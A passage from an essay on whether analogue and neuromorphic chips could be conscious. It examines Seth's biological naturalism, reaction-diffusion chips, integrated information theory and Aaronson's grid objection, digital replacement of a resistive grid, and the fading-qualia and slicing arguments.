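### What Seth adds

Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, agrees that brains do not divide neatly into software and hardware. He also argues in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* that analogue and neuromorphic chips tie a function more closely to its material than digital ones do. His example is Adrian Thompson's evolved circuits, some of which depended on where components lay relative to the chip's power supply. Others depended on the temperature of the room, which led Thompson to evolve circuits in refrigerators. By this standard, one of Thompson's tone detectors is closer to a brain than a well-made processor is,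 so dependence on the material is a poor sign of consciousness on its own.

Seth distinguishes weaker and stronger ways in which consciousness might depend on its material. In the weaker case, consciousness depends on functions that go beyond digital computation, such as continuous processes, field effects and fine timing. Theories based on rhythms fall under this weaker case. Another material might support these functions, but this isn't guaranteed.

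Seth favours the stronger case, in which a conscious system has to be alive in some relevant sense. Living cells constantly rebuild their own components and maintain the boundary between themselves and their surroundings, which biologists call autopoiesis. He connects this to experience through a theory that the brain perceives by predicting the causes of its sensory signals. These include signals from inside the body, and predicting their causes helps keep the body within the limits it needs to survive. He thinks emotions and moods are how this regulation feels, and that the regulation extends down to single cells. For example, he cites work suggesting that some spikes protect a neuron from a build-up of damaging oxygen compounds.

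If that is right, it helps to explain why animals have feelings about the state of their bodies. It does not show that every conscious thing must maintain a body, because evolution may have used experience for that purpose even if experience can also arise without it. Seth accepts that his argument is not conclusive and that the free energy principle, a theory it partly rests on, is still much debated. His view does not require conscious things to be carbon-based life.

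### A passive grid settles

A grid made only of resistors and capacitors fails the demand for a rhythm at the outset. If each node of the silicon retina's grid has a capacitance C, its voltage changes according to

C dV/dt = G(Vᵢₙ − V) + g Σ(Vₖ − V)

With steady light, the voltages move towards the values that minimise S, the sum of G(V − Vᵢₙ)² over all nodes and g(V − Vₖ)² over all links. The node equation gives the rate at which S changes:

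dS/dt = −2C Σ(dV/dt)²

The right-hand side is negative as long as any voltage is changing, so S keeps falling until every voltage stops changing. A rhythm would have to return the voltages to earlier values, which would require S to rise to its earlier value, and it cannot. The same argument, with a different S, applies to saturating resistors and resistive fuses.

Any disturbance to the grid shrinks at least as fast as e^(−Gt/C). With a time constant C/G of 10 milliseconds, less than 1 per cent of it remains after 50 milliseconds. A flickering light makes the grid oscillate at the same rate, but the oscillation stops soon after the flicker does. Godfrey-Smith holds that stimuli modify activity already under way in the brain. An ordinary grid has no such activity, because its inputs alone determine the voltages it settles to.

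The grid also separates scales cleanly, which is the opposite of what Milinkovic and Aru look for. Mahowald's measurements showed that one can predict how a signal fades from the length constant, without knowing how large the transistors' currents are.

### What active cells add

To sustain a rhythm, a circuit needs a source of energy and some way to push itself away from rest. A simplified pair of equations shows how. Let u be a fast variable that reinforces itself, and v a slower one that holds it back, both measured from their resting values:

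du/dt = pu − v
dv/dt = qu − rv

Here p is how strongly u reinforces itself, q how strongly u drives v, and r how quickly v fades. If q is greater than (p + r)²/4, a small disturbance makes both variables swing around their resting values. The swings die away if p is less than r and grow if p is greater. In a real circuit, growth stops when u leaves the range in which it reinforces itself, and a steady oscillation follows. A node of the passive grid has no v, and its p is negative.

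Serrano-Gotarredona and Linares-Barranco (2003), in *Log-Domain Implementation of Complex Dynamics Reaction-Diffusion Neural Networks*, built a chip with a row of ten cells of this general kind. Each cell has two variables and a response curve made of three straight segments, whose slopes and turning points the user can adjust. Circuits between neighbouring cells imitate diffusion by pulling each variable towards its value in the adjacent cells, so the coupling has the same form as the sum over neighbours in the grid equation. In such a reaction-diffusion system, the coupling spreads activity between cells, and the cells' own dynamics renew it.

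The chip is "log-domain" because each capacitor's voltage represents the logarithm of a variable, so the variable can change by a large factor while the voltage changes little. The coupling works through control voltages. Each coupling circuit supplies current to its own cell according to the difference between that cell's voltage and its neighbour's, so charge need not pass between cells as it does through a diffusor or a gap junction.

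Serrano-Gotarredona and Linares-Barranco showed three kinds of behaviour by changing the settings:

- **Travelling wave.** Each cell has one stable resting state. A large enough disturbance sends it on a brief excursion, after which it recovers. When they disturbed the first cell, it excited the second, and so on. The wave reached the tenth cell in about 0.9 milliseconds.
- **Trigger wave.** Each cell has two stable states. One cell that switches makes its neighbour switch, and the whole row ends up in the new state. The wave took about 0.5 milliseconds to go from the second cell to the tenth.
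- **Oscillation.** The only resting state is unstable, so a cell leaves it and cycles indefinitely, whatever its starting point.

A signal on a passive row weakens at every link, but in the travelling wave each cell regenerates the pulse using power from the chip's supply. In the travelling-wave setting, each cell draws about 3.5 microwatts even at rest, roughly 80 times the average for a pixel on Mead and Mahowald's 1988 silicon retina.

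### How close the chip comes

Charge moves back and forth on the oscillating chip, so the chip itself has a rhythm. Its cells also do some of what a nerve membrane does. They store charge, respond disproportionately to a large enough stimulus, and need time to recover. Godfrey-Smith requires something resembling membranes but not the same materials, so the chip arguably meets this condition.

The evidence for a large-scale rhythm is weaker. A travelling wave is a single pulse and a trigger wave is a single switch, so neither is a rhythm. For the oscillating setting, Serrano-Gotarredona and Linares-Barranco report the waveforms of one cell, which doesn't show that neighbouring cells oscillated in step. By the coupling rule, ten cells would synchronize only if the coupling outweighed the differences in their natural frequencies. Those differences could be large, given the usual mismatch between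 transistors.

The number of cells is a smaller obstacle. Hydra, a relative of jellyfish with at most a few thousand neurons, has simple large-scale rhythms. Serrano-Gotarredona and Linares-Barranco calculate that 1,024 of their circuit cells would fit into 27 square millimetres.

Godfrey-Smith's requirement that the sizes and shapes of the parts affect the rhythm is harder to apply. The chip meets it trivially, because a larger capacitor charges more slowly, but a user can cancel this effect by raising the currents, or slow the whole chip as much as desired by lowering them. Geometry would matter more if a designer joined the ends of a long row of excitable cells into a ring. A pulse sent one way around the ring would keep circulating if each cell recovered before the pulse returned. At the measured speed of about a tenth of a millisecond per cell, the pulse would circle a ring of 500 cells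 about 20 times a second and a ring of 1,000 cells about 10 times a second.

Even then, the chip would have only one of the two kinds of activity. It has no network of spiking cells for the rhythm to influence, whereas Neurogrid and Braindrop have such networks and spread their signals through passive grids. A designer could combine the two by letting an oscillating cell raise and lower the voltage of the silicon neurons around it and feeding their spikes back into the cell. To have a point of view, the machine would also need senses and a way to act. Godfrey-Smith thinks robots with good senses are already closer to having one than language models are.

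In his view, there may be no exact point at which such a machine goes from merely resembling a nervous system to meeting the conditions. He argues that two systems are functionally alike only to some degree, since details such as timing can always differ slightly, and that consciousness itself probably has no sharp lower limit. A partial match could therefore matter, but he gives no scale for measuring it.

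Hunt and Schooler's theory would be easier to satisfy. Under it, the row would have a simple combined mind if the ten cells locked together and exchanged information faster as a result. Milinkovic and Aru's conditions are harder to meet. Silicon neurons do combine continuous voltages with discrete spikes, but Serrano-Gotarredona and Linares-Barranco chose settings at which, in simulation, the waves survived random variations of 20 per cent in the cells' parameters, so the large-scale behaviour would depend as little as possible on the details of individual cells. (Brains also keep working when individual cells die, so robustness alone can't disqualify a system.) The chip's energy supply doesn't constrain its activity either, because a cell can fire repeatedly without running short. A designer could change that by running each cell from a small local store of charge that activity drained.

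That would still fall short of Seth's stronger requirement. A starved cell on the chip would only have less charge to work with, while a living neuron uses some of its energy to replace its own proteins and membrane. If a transistor on the chip fails, the other cells cannot rebuild it.

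## Integrated information theory and the case of a grid

According to integrated information theory, a machine's consciousness depends on how its physical parts affect one another. The machine need not be alive, have a rhythm or produce a particular kind of field. The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi introduced the theory in 2004, and he and his colleagues believe that grid-like structures meet its requirements unusually well. In *Integrated Information Theory*, Tononi and Boly (2025) attribute human consciousness mainly to areas at the back and centre of the cortex, where neurons form a dense lattice of connections. The cerebellum has over four times as many neurons as the cortex, but they belong to small modules that work largely independently, and widespread damage there does not directly affect consciousness.

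Tononi and Boly start from features they think every experience has. For example, every experience is a single whole, so its physical basis must have effects as a whole that its parts do not have separately. Integrated information measures those effects.

### Two units that copy each other

Suppose a system has two units, each either on or off, and at every step each unit copies the other's state. If the first is on and the second is off, they swap. Knowing both present states lets us predict both next states, which amounts to two bits of information. If we cut the connections and replace each unit's input with a coin toss, the present states no longer help predict the next ones. Both bits are lost because they depended on the connections between the units. If each unit had copied its own state instead, the cut would have changed nothing, and the integrated information would be zero.

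The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)*, gives a simplified definition that extends to larger systems. Divide the system into two parts, A and B. Hold B in its present state, set A at random, and measure how unpredictable B's next state becomes, in bits. This is the effective information from A to B, written EI(A→B). Then do the same in the other direction and add the results:

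Φ(A,B) = EI(A→B) + EI(B→A)

The system's Φ is the total for its weakest division, the one with the lowest total relative to the size of the smaller part. The copying pair has one bit in each direction, so its Φ is 2.

Tononi's current version of the theory gives a system zero if A affects B but B does not affect A, whereas Aaronson's sum can still be positive. The current version also uses two quantities. The first, φₛ, determines where a conscious system ends, because a set of units qualifies only if its φₛ is higher than that of every set that overlaps it. The second, Φ, adds up the causes and effects of all the subsets within that system, along with the ways these overlap. A system of *n* units has up to 2ⁿ − 1 such subsets, and *k* subsets allow up to 2ᵏ − 1 overlaps. Two units therefore allow 3 subsets and 7 overlaps, while five units allow 31 subsets and about 2.1 billion overlaps.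 Nobody could calculate Φ this way for a silicon retina with thousands of nodes.

### Why a grid might feel like space

Haun and Tononi argued in 2019 that the theory can explain why space feels extended. Tononi and Boly summarise the argument using the example of an empty sky. A person can pick out a region of any size in it. Each region overlaps itself, may contain or partly overlap others, and can merge with an overlapping region to form a larger one. Haun and Tononi looked for a physical structure whose causes and effects are related in the same way, and found that those of a grid are.

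*Integrated information theory* (Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues, 2026) explains the match with simple units that all update together. A row of five units has 31 possible groups, but only 15 are unbroken runs. Splitting units 2, 3 and 4 cuts a connection and loses some information about what the units will do next. Units 2 and 4 have no direct connection, so splitting that pair loses nothing. Only the unbroken groups count as wholes, and in a two-dimensional grid these groups overlap in the same pattern as the regions of the sky. For such simple systems, this follows from the wiring alone, so there is no need to calculate Φ.

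Integrated information theory predicts that a change in connections can change experience even if neural activity stays the same. Tononi and Boly cite an experiment designed to test this. Researchers repeatedly flashed two nearby spots together to temporarily strengthen the connections between the matching places in the visual cortex. Afterwards, people saw the distance between two other spots as shorter. But Tononi and Boly say only that the activity was "presumably unchanged", and stronger connections could also have changed how the cortex processed the spots.

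The geometrical match is also easy to obtain. Patches on a sheet of paper overlap, contain one another and merge in the same way. Tononi and Boly answer that people derived geometry from their experience of space, so the experience is what needs explaining. Even if they are right, the argument shows at most that a grid is a suitable basis for spatial experience in a brain that is already conscious. The conclusion that a grid on its own experiences anything depends on the rest of the theory.

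### Aaronson's useless grid

In 2014, Aaronson objected that the theory attributes vast amounts of consciousness to systems that do almost nothing. His main example is a system that evaluates a polynomial at many points, a calculation used in the error-correcting codes on CDs and DVDs. Every large set of outputs depends on every large set of inputs, and with a small modification the system's Φ equals half its information content. The Φ of a large enough version would exceed any plausible Φ for a human brain. Such a system would not need an impossible number of wires, because networks in which each logic gate connects to only a few others can spread information almost as well.

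Tononi replied that such a network would be conscious, and that even a plain square grid would be enough. Aaronson quotes the reply at length in *Giulio Tononi and Me*. The grid is made of XOR gates, which output 1 if an odd number of their inputs are 1, so changing any single input changes the output.

If the grid has 1,000 × 1,000 gates, a cut down the middle leaves 1,000 gates on each side that depend on a neighbour across it. Randomising one side makes those 1,000 outputs on the other side random, so the total for both directions is 2,000 bits. In a single row of a million gates, a cut in the middle gives only 2 bits. Φ grows as the square root of the number of gates in a square grid, but stays constant in a row. (Cutting off one corner gate would sever far fewer connections than cutting the grid in half, but the simplified definition disregards this because it divides by the size of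 the smaller part.)

Pruss (2024), in *A bit more fun with Integrated Information Theory*, points out that the grid's Φ grows as the square root of its size even when every gate is at 0 and nothing changes. According to Tononi and Boly, inactive units still contribute to consciousness because they would respond if disturbed, and only disabled units, which would not respond, stop contributing.

Tononi argues that the grid shows why a theory is needed, since common sense has often been wrong about nature. He would judge the theory by facts about brains, such as the difference between the cortex and the cerebellum. He also argues that seeing a blank screen is a rich experience, because every location and distance on it is available at once. In his view, something with the causal structure of a grid must produce this experience.

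Aaronson thinks common sense plays a different role here, because clear cases fix what a word means. A new definition of temperature that made ice hotter than boiling water would be wrong, and he thinks the same is true of a definition of consciousness that gets people or walls wrong. He adds that seeing a wall is no evidence that the wall has experiences. Looking at a rope also reveals plenty of structure, he argues, yet the theory gives a row of gates almost no Φ. He also accuses Tononi of inconsistency for treating it as established that the cerebellum isn't conscious but refusing to do the same for the grid.

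One of Aaronson's readers partly defended Tononi. People with damage to the cerebellum can report what they experience, and their reports are evidence that the cerebellum does not contribute to their experience, whether or not it has a separate experience of its own. Such reports can be used to test a theory's predictions about where a conscious system ends. This defence works for the boundary of human consciousness, but an isolated grid cannot make comparable reports. The evidence from brains therefore gives little reason to accept the theory's prediction about the grid, and Aaronson's intuition is a reason to doubt it, though not a conclusive one.

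Barrett and colleagues try to make the verdict less extreme. They say that an inactive grid would have an unchanging experience of empty space, with no objects and no sense of time. Its average Φ over time would be high, but its experience would have no variety and very little complexity. They therefore deny that a high Φ means a lot of consciousness, whereas Tononi and Boly identify the quantity of consciousness with Φ. On Tononi and Boly's view, a grid with ten times a person's Φ would have ten times as much consciousness. Pautz (2015) calls this consequence weird in *What is Integrated Information Theory a Theory Of?*.

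### From logic gates to voltages

A resistive grid meets one of the theory's requirements because each resistor lets the nodes at its two ends affect each other. Under the theory's rule about boundaries, the sensors in Mead and Mahowald's retina would lie outside any conscious system that the grid formed, because the grid cannot affect them. The sensors in Mahowald's 1991 retina might belong to such a system, because they and the grid can affect each other.

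In Neurogrid and Braindrop, the silicon neurons affect the mesh only through digital routing. Tononi and Boly argue that loops of this kind integrate a system much less than a lattice does, which is why they exclude the loops that run from the cortex through the cerebellum and back. By the same reasoning, the passive mesh would be a better candidate for consciousness than the silicon neurons.

A grid of XOR gates has high Φ, but a grid of resistors may not. Changing one input always switches an XOR gate, whereas changing the voltage of one neighbour moves a resistive node's voltage only slightly. Whether that counts as a change of state depends on how one divides the voltage into states. The length constant also matters, because the nodes hardly affect one another if it is very short, and if it is very long they all settle near the same voltage, leaving the grid with few distinct states.

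Two nodes are enough to show the difficulty. Suppose one resistor joins them, an equal resistor connects each to ground, and they receive no other input. Each node's capacitance divided by its conductance to ground is 10 milliseconds. Each node starts at either 0 or 100 millivolts. After 10 milliseconds, its voltage is 21 per cent of its own starting value plus 16 per cent of its neighbour's. The simplified definition requires choosing a threshold above which a node counts as on.

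| Threshold | A node is on after 10 milliseconds if | Φ if both start off | Φ if both start on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 millivolts | Either node was on | 2 bits | 0 |
| 18 millivolts | It was on itself | 0 | 0 |
| 30 millivolts | Both nodes were on | 0 | 2 bits |
| 50 millivolts | Never | 0 | 0 |

Φ also depends on the time step. After only 1 millisecond, each node retains 82 per cent of its own starting voltage and gains 8 per cent of its neighbour's. Each node therefore keeps its own state at all four thresholds, so Φ is zero.

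Tononi and Boly would reply that the theory dictates the choice, because the correct units, states and time step are the ones that give the system the highest integrated information. Of the four thresholds in the table, that would be 10 millivolts when both nodes start in the "off" state and 30 millivolts when both start in the "on" state, so the meaning of "on" would change with the state of the circuit. A full analysis would also have to cover groups of nodes, parts of transistors and every possible time step. If the parts of a single transistor had a higher φₛ than the grid as a whole, the grid would count as a collection of tiny conscious systems, which the theory's supporters call "ontological dust", rather than as a single one.

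### Does Φ have a value?

Barrett and Mediano (2019), in *The Phi measure of integrated information is not well-defined*, argue that the theory has more fundamental problems than the difficulty of finding the best description. They identify three problems with the version current at the time.

One problem is that the formula requires a measure of distance between states. If a unit can have more than two states, there are several reasonable measures and no obvious way to choose between them. Tononi and Boly say that the current theory uses the only measure of information that fits its requirements, which would remove this problem if they are right.

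Another problem is that the calculation starts by treating every possible state as equally likely. This makes no sense for a continuous quantity with no definite limits, such as a neuron's membrane voltage. It can be done for a chip, since the power supply limits the voltages, but someone must still choose whether to treat all voltages or all currents as equally likely. In the diffusor retina, currents represent the signals and depend exponentially on voltage. If the currents range over five powers of ten, 90 per cent of them fall in the top power of ten when all currents are equally likely, but only 20 per cent do when all voltages are.

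The remaining problem is memory. The formula requires the probability of each next state given only the present one, which many descriptions of a system do not supply. In the two-node example, with a threshold of 30 millivolts, if both nodes are on at 100 millivolts, they will be at 37 after 10 milliseconds and still on. If both are on at 40, they will be at 15 and off. Knowing that they are on now is therefore not enough to predict their next state, and it would help to know how long they have been on. Barrett and Mediano point out that a single description with this kind of memory leaves Φ undefined, because the theory requires comparing all descriptions.

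Johannes Kleiner and Sean Tull suggested in 2021 that considering whole future sequences of states might solve the problem. Barrett and colleagues reply that the calculation must still assign probabilities to parts of the system whose present state it treats as unknown, and that in a system with memory, these probabilities do not determine what happens next.

Tononi and Boly assume that the physical world consists of a finite number of smallest units that change in discrete steps. If that is true, one could give equal weight to every microscopic state in which a node counts as on, and calculate the probabilities from those states. But the most successful theories in physics use continuous fields, as Barrett and colleagues note. Also, nobody has identified the smallest units of a transistor in integrated information theory's sense.

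Barrett and colleagues also say that no one has calculated Φ for a realistic model of any physical system. Tests on people use substitutes for Φ. The most successful substitute measures how varied the brain's electrical response to a magnetic pulse is, and gives lower values in deep sleep and under anaesthesia than in waking. It is useful for assessing patients with brain injuries, but other theories of consciousness can also explain these results, and it provides no way to estimate the Φ of a chip.

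### Information in the field

Barrett (2014), in *An Integration of Integrated Information Theory with Fundamental Physics*, proposes defining integrated information on continuous fields instead of separate units. He reasons that if consciousness is a basic property of matter, it should belong to whatever physics treats as basic. He thinks the electromagnetic field is the only known field that can form complex enough structures at the scale of a brain.

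His example is a photodiode, a light sensor that has one bit under an earlier version of the theory because it is either on or off. Electrons inside its wire fluctuate among very many states, and the surrounding field reflects them. The one-bit figure therefore depends on an observer choosing to ignore nearly everything the device is doing. A formula for fields would use the field's value at every point, so nobody would have to choose units.

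Barrett does not have such a formula, but speculates that it might use thermodynamic entropy, which describes a system's physical disorder, instead of the entropy of communication theory, which describes an observer's uncertainty. In 2026, he and his colleagues still thought the theory needed a version for fields, but did not know whether one was possible. Tononi and Koch had meanwhile published *A reply to Barrett (2016)*, and Tononi and Boly's 2025 account keeps the discrete units.

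Unlike the field theories of McFadden and Pockett, Barrett's proposal bases consciousness on integration, not just on the field's presence or shape. He also rejects the idea that an experience could continue in the field independently of the neurons, because they support the complex field and cutting their connections would change it.

The change would affect the result for a resistive grid. Moving the pixels further apart can change the field between them without changing the node voltages. Φ would then stay the same if calculated from the voltages, but could rise or fall if calculated from the field.

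### The same grid in software

Integrated information theory treats a simulated grid very differently from a physical one. Suppose a computer simulates the two units that copy each other. It stores their states in two memory cells, but neither cell acts directly on the other. A processor reads both values and writes each into the other's cell. The theory applies to the transistors that do this work and their effects on one another, not to the connections that exist only in the program. Tononi and Boly hold that present-day computers could do everything people do without experiencing anything, which they call "doing without being".

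Aaronson also doubts integrated information theory because any system with a high Φ could be simulated perfectly on a machine with a low Φ, such as a computer made of two huge halves joined by a weak link. The two systems would behave identically, so the only relevant difference between them would be Φ itself, which is the quantity in dispute. Tononi and Boly accept this difference because they identify an experience with a system's causal structure rather than its behavior.

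The theory does not rule out all digital hardware, because Tononi's grid was made of logic gates. A conventional processor that updates a simulated silicon retina one node at a time would have a very different causal structure from a chip with a small processor at every pixel and direct links between neighbours. The chip might have a much higher Φ, even though both would run the same smoothing calculation.

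## Replacing the grid with a digital calculation

A processor can also replace only the grid and leave the rest of the chip in place. If the chip's other circuits then behave as before, a theory can distinguish the two versions only by something other than behaviour.

### Three versions of one chip

Version A has about a thousand active cells joined by a resistive grid. The cells can oscillate or fire, like those on Serrano-Gotarredona and Linares-Barranco's chip. Each cell drives its own node of the grid through a conductance, and the node's voltage in turn shifts the cell's.

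Version B has the same cells but no grid. A converter at each node turns the cell's output into a number, a processor solves the grid's equations, and a second converter sets the node to the voltage the grid would have produced.

In version C, the cells sit in a three-dimensional conducting medium. Each cell touches the medium at two points and responds to the potential difference between them. It takes in current at one point and returns it at the other.

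A and B differ only in what joins the cells, so comparing them is a fair test of whether the grid's physics matters. C also changes how signals fade in the medium and has cells that respond to a gradient instead of a level, so its cells would not behave like those in A.

### How accurate the processor must be

A grid voltage can take any value within its range, while a converter has a fixed number of steps. However, heat limits how much the finer values can matter. Charge carriers move at random, so the voltage at every node fluctuates. The typical size of the fluctuation is √(kT/C), where k is Boltzmann's constant, T the absolute temperature and C the capacitance. For a node of 100 femtofarads at room temperature, this is

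√(4.1 × 10⁻²¹ J / 10⁻¹³ F) ≈ 0.2 millivolts

The resistances do not appear in the formula, so changing the strength of the coupling would not reduce the noise at the node. Amplifiers also add noise.

Twelve bits divide a range of 1 volt into 4,096 steps of 0.24 millivolts. Rounding to the nearest step adds a typical error of 0.07 millivolts, which raises the total fluctuation by about 6 per cent. With fourteen bits, the increase is less than half a per cent.

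A cell could still detect a signal smaller than the noise by averaging over time, even if the voltage is rounded. Suppose the correct voltage is a quarter of the way from one step to the next. If the voltage fluctuates by about one step before rounding, the output jumps between neighbouring steps, and its average is close to the correct voltage. The program therefore has to add random fluctuations like those of the grid before it rounds. It needs them anyway, because noise sometimes makes a cell fire when the cell is close to its threshold.

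Twelve bits are enough for the converters but not for the arithmetic. If the grid has a time constant of 10 milliseconds and the processor updates it every 2.4 microseconds, a voltage that is 100 millivolts from its final value moves by only a tenth of a twelve-bit step per update. Rounding to twelve bits after every update would therefore stop the voltage from moving. The processor has to store longer numbers and round only the output.

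Even then, B would not match A spike for spike. Two runs of A from the same starting point would also differ, because the noise would be different each time. But B can match A's range of possible behavior, and more bits make the match closer. Two copies of A from the same factory would differ far more, since mismatched transistors can shift a cell's threshold by several millivolts.

### How fast it must be

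Just over 2,000 samples a second may not be enough for a digital processor to replace the grid, even if the cells don't respond to anything above 1,000 cycles a second. Under the sampling theorem, that rate is enough to reconstruct the signal, because it provides slightly more than two samples per cycle of the highest frequency. But the reconstruction uses samples from after each moment as well as before it, and a processor in a feedback loop has to respond before the later samples arrive. A late correction can also make the loop oscillate when the grid would have settled.

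A safer rule is to update each node before its voltage can move by a full step. If a cell's output jumps by 1 volt, its node starts to move at 1 volt per time constant. With a time constant of 10 milliseconds, the node crosses one of the 4,096 steps in 2.4 microseconds, so the processor must update it about 410,000 times a second. A time constant of 0.1 milliseconds would require about 41 million updates a second.

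Each update takes roughly ten operations per node, because a node depends on its own input and on six neighbours. For 1,024 nodes, calculating the slower grid takes about 4 billion operations a second, which an ordinary processor can manage. The faster grid takes about 400 billion, and every result has to arrive within 24 nanoseconds. The digital calculation is feasible, but it takes many operations to do what a mesh of resistors does by itself.

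The need for speed also removes one common objection to digital minds. Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025) classify such objections in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* and point out that the usual definition of a computation doesn't include physical time. A computer could pause for 1,000 years halfway through an experience and still complete the same program. B can't pause, because its cells would keep going in the meantime.

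### The case for treating A and B alike

On a functionalist view, B has the same experiences as A. In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, Chalmers (1995) defines a system's functional organisation by its components, the states each can be in, and how each state depends on earlier states and inputs. He argues that two systems with the same organisation have the same experiences, provided the organisation is described in enough detail to determine how they are disposed to behave. For A and B, a description of the cells and how they influence one another is detailed enough.

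Chalmers supports this with a thought experiment in which surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with silicon chips that do the same job. The person goes on talking and acting as before. If the fully silicon version had no experience, then experience must have either vanished suddenly or faded during the process. If it vanished suddenly, the replacement of a single neuron would have removed it, and no known fundamental law has a jump of that kind. If it faded, someone halfway through would see pale pink while sincerely describing bright red, and would be rational and attentive yet wrong about almost everything they were experiencing. Chalmers finds it much more plausible that experience would not fade.

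A second thought experiment concerns the kind of experience. If silicon turned red experiences into blue ones, there would have to be two stages of the replacement that differed in no more than a tenth of the brain but had noticeably different experiences. Surgeons could install both versions of that tenth with a switch between them. Flipping the switch would change what the person saw, but they wouldn't notice, because everything they thought and said would go on as before.

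The switch would be easier to build on a chip than in a brain, since a designer could put the grid and the processor side by side and connect the cells to either. But the argument applies only to a subject with beliefs about its own experience. A thousand cells would not have such beliefs, so the test would require a much larger machine of the same design that was already conscious and could describe what it saw.

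Using one processor for all the nodes does not change the argument. Chalmers imagines tiny people replacing the neurons and then taking over each other's tasks, until one person does all the work from written records. He thinks the experience would survive, though it would not belong to that person.

Chalmers presents this as a plausibility argument, not a proof. His principle also doesn't specify which materials can have the right organisation. Mogensen notes in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that the principle could be true even if the laws of nature allowed only neurons and similar cells to have that organisation. The noise calculation addresses this doubt for a resistive grid, but not for the cells of a brain.

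### What a replacement leaves out

In *AI and Consciousness*, Schwitzgebel (2026) objects that people's reports about their experience may fail during gradual replacement, because the replacement parts guarantee the same reports whether or not the experience remains. Ned Block similarly objects that inferring unchanged experience from unchanged behaviour begs the question. Besides the reports, Chalmers relies on the assumption that rational beings are not badly wrong about their own experience. But the evidence for that assumption comes from beings who still have their original brains.

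Godfrey-Smith rejects an earlier step, the claim that the replacements would do exactly the same thing as the neurons. He holds that two systems are functionally alike only to some degree, so small differences would add up as the surgery went on. Experience could change along with them, "First a little, then a lot." The change would be visible from outside, so the person halfway through would not be the perfect functional copy that Chalmers describes.

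Chalmers replies that neurons are noisy, so a replacement only has to produce a result within the range that the original might have produced. Godfrey-Smith answers that noise is part of how living systems work. Neurons also change as they are used and never respond to the same stimulus in quite the same way twice, so comparing single operations misses differences that build up over time.

Schwitzgebel summarises Rosa Cao's examples of what a replacement neuron would have to copy. A neuron's membrane has tens of thousands of ion channels with different sensitivities. Nitric oxide passes straight through the membrane and acts on structures inside the cell. Many internal changes also accumulate without immediately affecting spiking. He concludes that probably only another biological neuron could do all this.

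These points are weak objections to replacing a grid. Resistors don't learn, and the past affects the grid only through the charges on its nodes, so its equations describe nearly everything it does. Brain fluid is harder to replace because it carries ions, transmitters and nitric oxide as well as current, and a processor that fed back only the electrical potential would leave out those substances.

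B also keeps much of what Godfrey-Smith thinks matters. Its cells still oscillate, and real charge moves back and forth in them. B lacks only the flow of charge between cells, and he does not say how much its absence would matter.

### Dedicated parts and shared parts

The arrangement of the hardware might matter even if A and B behave alike. Shiller (2026), in *Neuromorphic Hardware and the Prospect of AI Enbrainment*, defines "enbrainment" as the degree to which dedicated pieces of hardware carry out the main parts of a mind's algorithm. In a fully enbrained system, each piece keeps the same function over time and serves only that system. A chip built for Bitcoin mining has circuits with fixed functions. So does the hardware behind an online random-number service, but it serves many unrelated users.

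A is highly enbrained because each node always does the same thing. In B, one processor calculates the nodes' voltages one at a time, and a node's voltage may move from one part of memory to another.

Shiller gives several reasons why this could matter. One is the objection that almost anything can count as running almost any program, because a complex object passes through so many states that someone can always match them to the program's steps. John Searle claimed, for example, that a wall could count as running a word processor. A theory that ties experience to computation needs a way to exclude the wall. It could require separate physical parts for separate parts of the program, a condition Chalmers has considered without fully endorsing.

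A would meet that condition. B would partly meet it if each voltage had a fixed place in memory, but the nodes would still share arithmetic circuits. Giving every node its own small processor would remove most of the difference, and the chip would still be digital. Enbrainment therefore counts against sharing hardware rather than against calculating digitally. Shiller says only that enbrainment may matter, and accepts that brains also reuse some of their circuits.

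### Cutting a computer in two

If consciousness depends only on computation, it may be hard to say how many conscious beings a machine contains. *The "Slicing Problem" for Computational Theories of Consciousness* (Gómez-Emilsson and Percy, 2022) describes an imaginary computer in which a stream of water stands for 1 and no stream for 0. In one kind of gate, two streams collide and fall into an output pipe, while a single stream shoots past it. The gates work the same way at every depth, so a thin sheet can slide through the whole machine and split each stream lengthwise. That leaves two computers, each with half the water and running the original program. Pulling out the sheet turns them back into one.

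Suppose the program produces an experience. If there are two experiences while the sheet is in, inserting it has created a conscious being without adding any water, and more sheets would create more beings. If there is only one because the two programs are identical, a theorist has to explain what happens when the halves begin to differ. A second being could appear at the smallest difference, at some threshold, or gradually, as a fraction of a being. Counting identical programs as one would also imply, strangely, that making several sufferers' states identical reduces suffering.

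Gómez-Emilsson and Percy say that the problem extends to analogue computers and to integrated information theory. It certainly extends to version A. If we cut every resistor, capacitor and transistor in half lengthwise, all the conductances and capacitances would fall by half. Their ratios would stay the same, and so would the length and time constants, so each half would do what the whole chip did.

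The halves of A, however, would differ from the start, because thermal noise fluctuates independently in each. Halving the capacitance also raises that noise from 0.2 to about 0.29 millivolts at each node. Digital circuits can stay identical for much longer because they remove small errors. So the idea that identical computations share one experience would hardly apply to A.

Gómez-Emilsson and Percy think field theories could avoid the problem. Each half of a divided field would have less energy than the whole, so the total amount of consciousness need not grow, and some fields may have no direction in which a cut produces two copies. But energy alone is a poor measure of consciousness, since a power line's field has far more energy than a brain's. It is also unclear whether cutting version C would produce two beings. An insulating sheet placed along a surface that no current crosses would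 leave the field on both sides unchanged, but the two sides could no longer influence each other through the medium. There might then be two beings if consciousness depends on the field's effects, but not if it depends only on the field's shape.

Supporters of computational theories can accept that the sheet doubles the number of experiences, so the argument does not refute their theories. Nick Bostrom accepts that duplicating a computation duplicates the experience, and even that a system can have a fraction of an experience. The argument also gives no reason to favour the grid over the processor, because both can be cut in two.

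### What each view implies

The table shows whether each version joins its cells in a way that satisfies each view, assuming there are enough cells, organised well enough, to meet the view's other conditions. The confidence column shows how clearly the view implies the verdict, not how likely the view is to be true.

| View | A: grid | B: processor | C: medium | Reason | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
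| Functionalism (Chalmers) | Yes | Yes | Depends on its organisation | A and B have the same organisation; C's is different | High for A and B matching |
| McFadden's field view | Probably not | Probably not | Perhaps | Only C's cells affect one another through a shared field | Moderate |
| Pockett's field view | Unknown | Same as A | Unknown | The field's shape is what counts, and the nodes of A and B have the same voltages | High for A and B matching, low otherwise |
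| Large-scale dynamics (Godfrey-Smith) | Perhaps | Perhaps, but less likely | Perhaps | The cells oscillate in all three, but no charge passes between them in B | Low |
| Shared resonance (Hunt and Schooler) | If the cells lock together | If the cells lock together | If the cells lock together | A shared rhythm has to speed up the exchange of information | Low |
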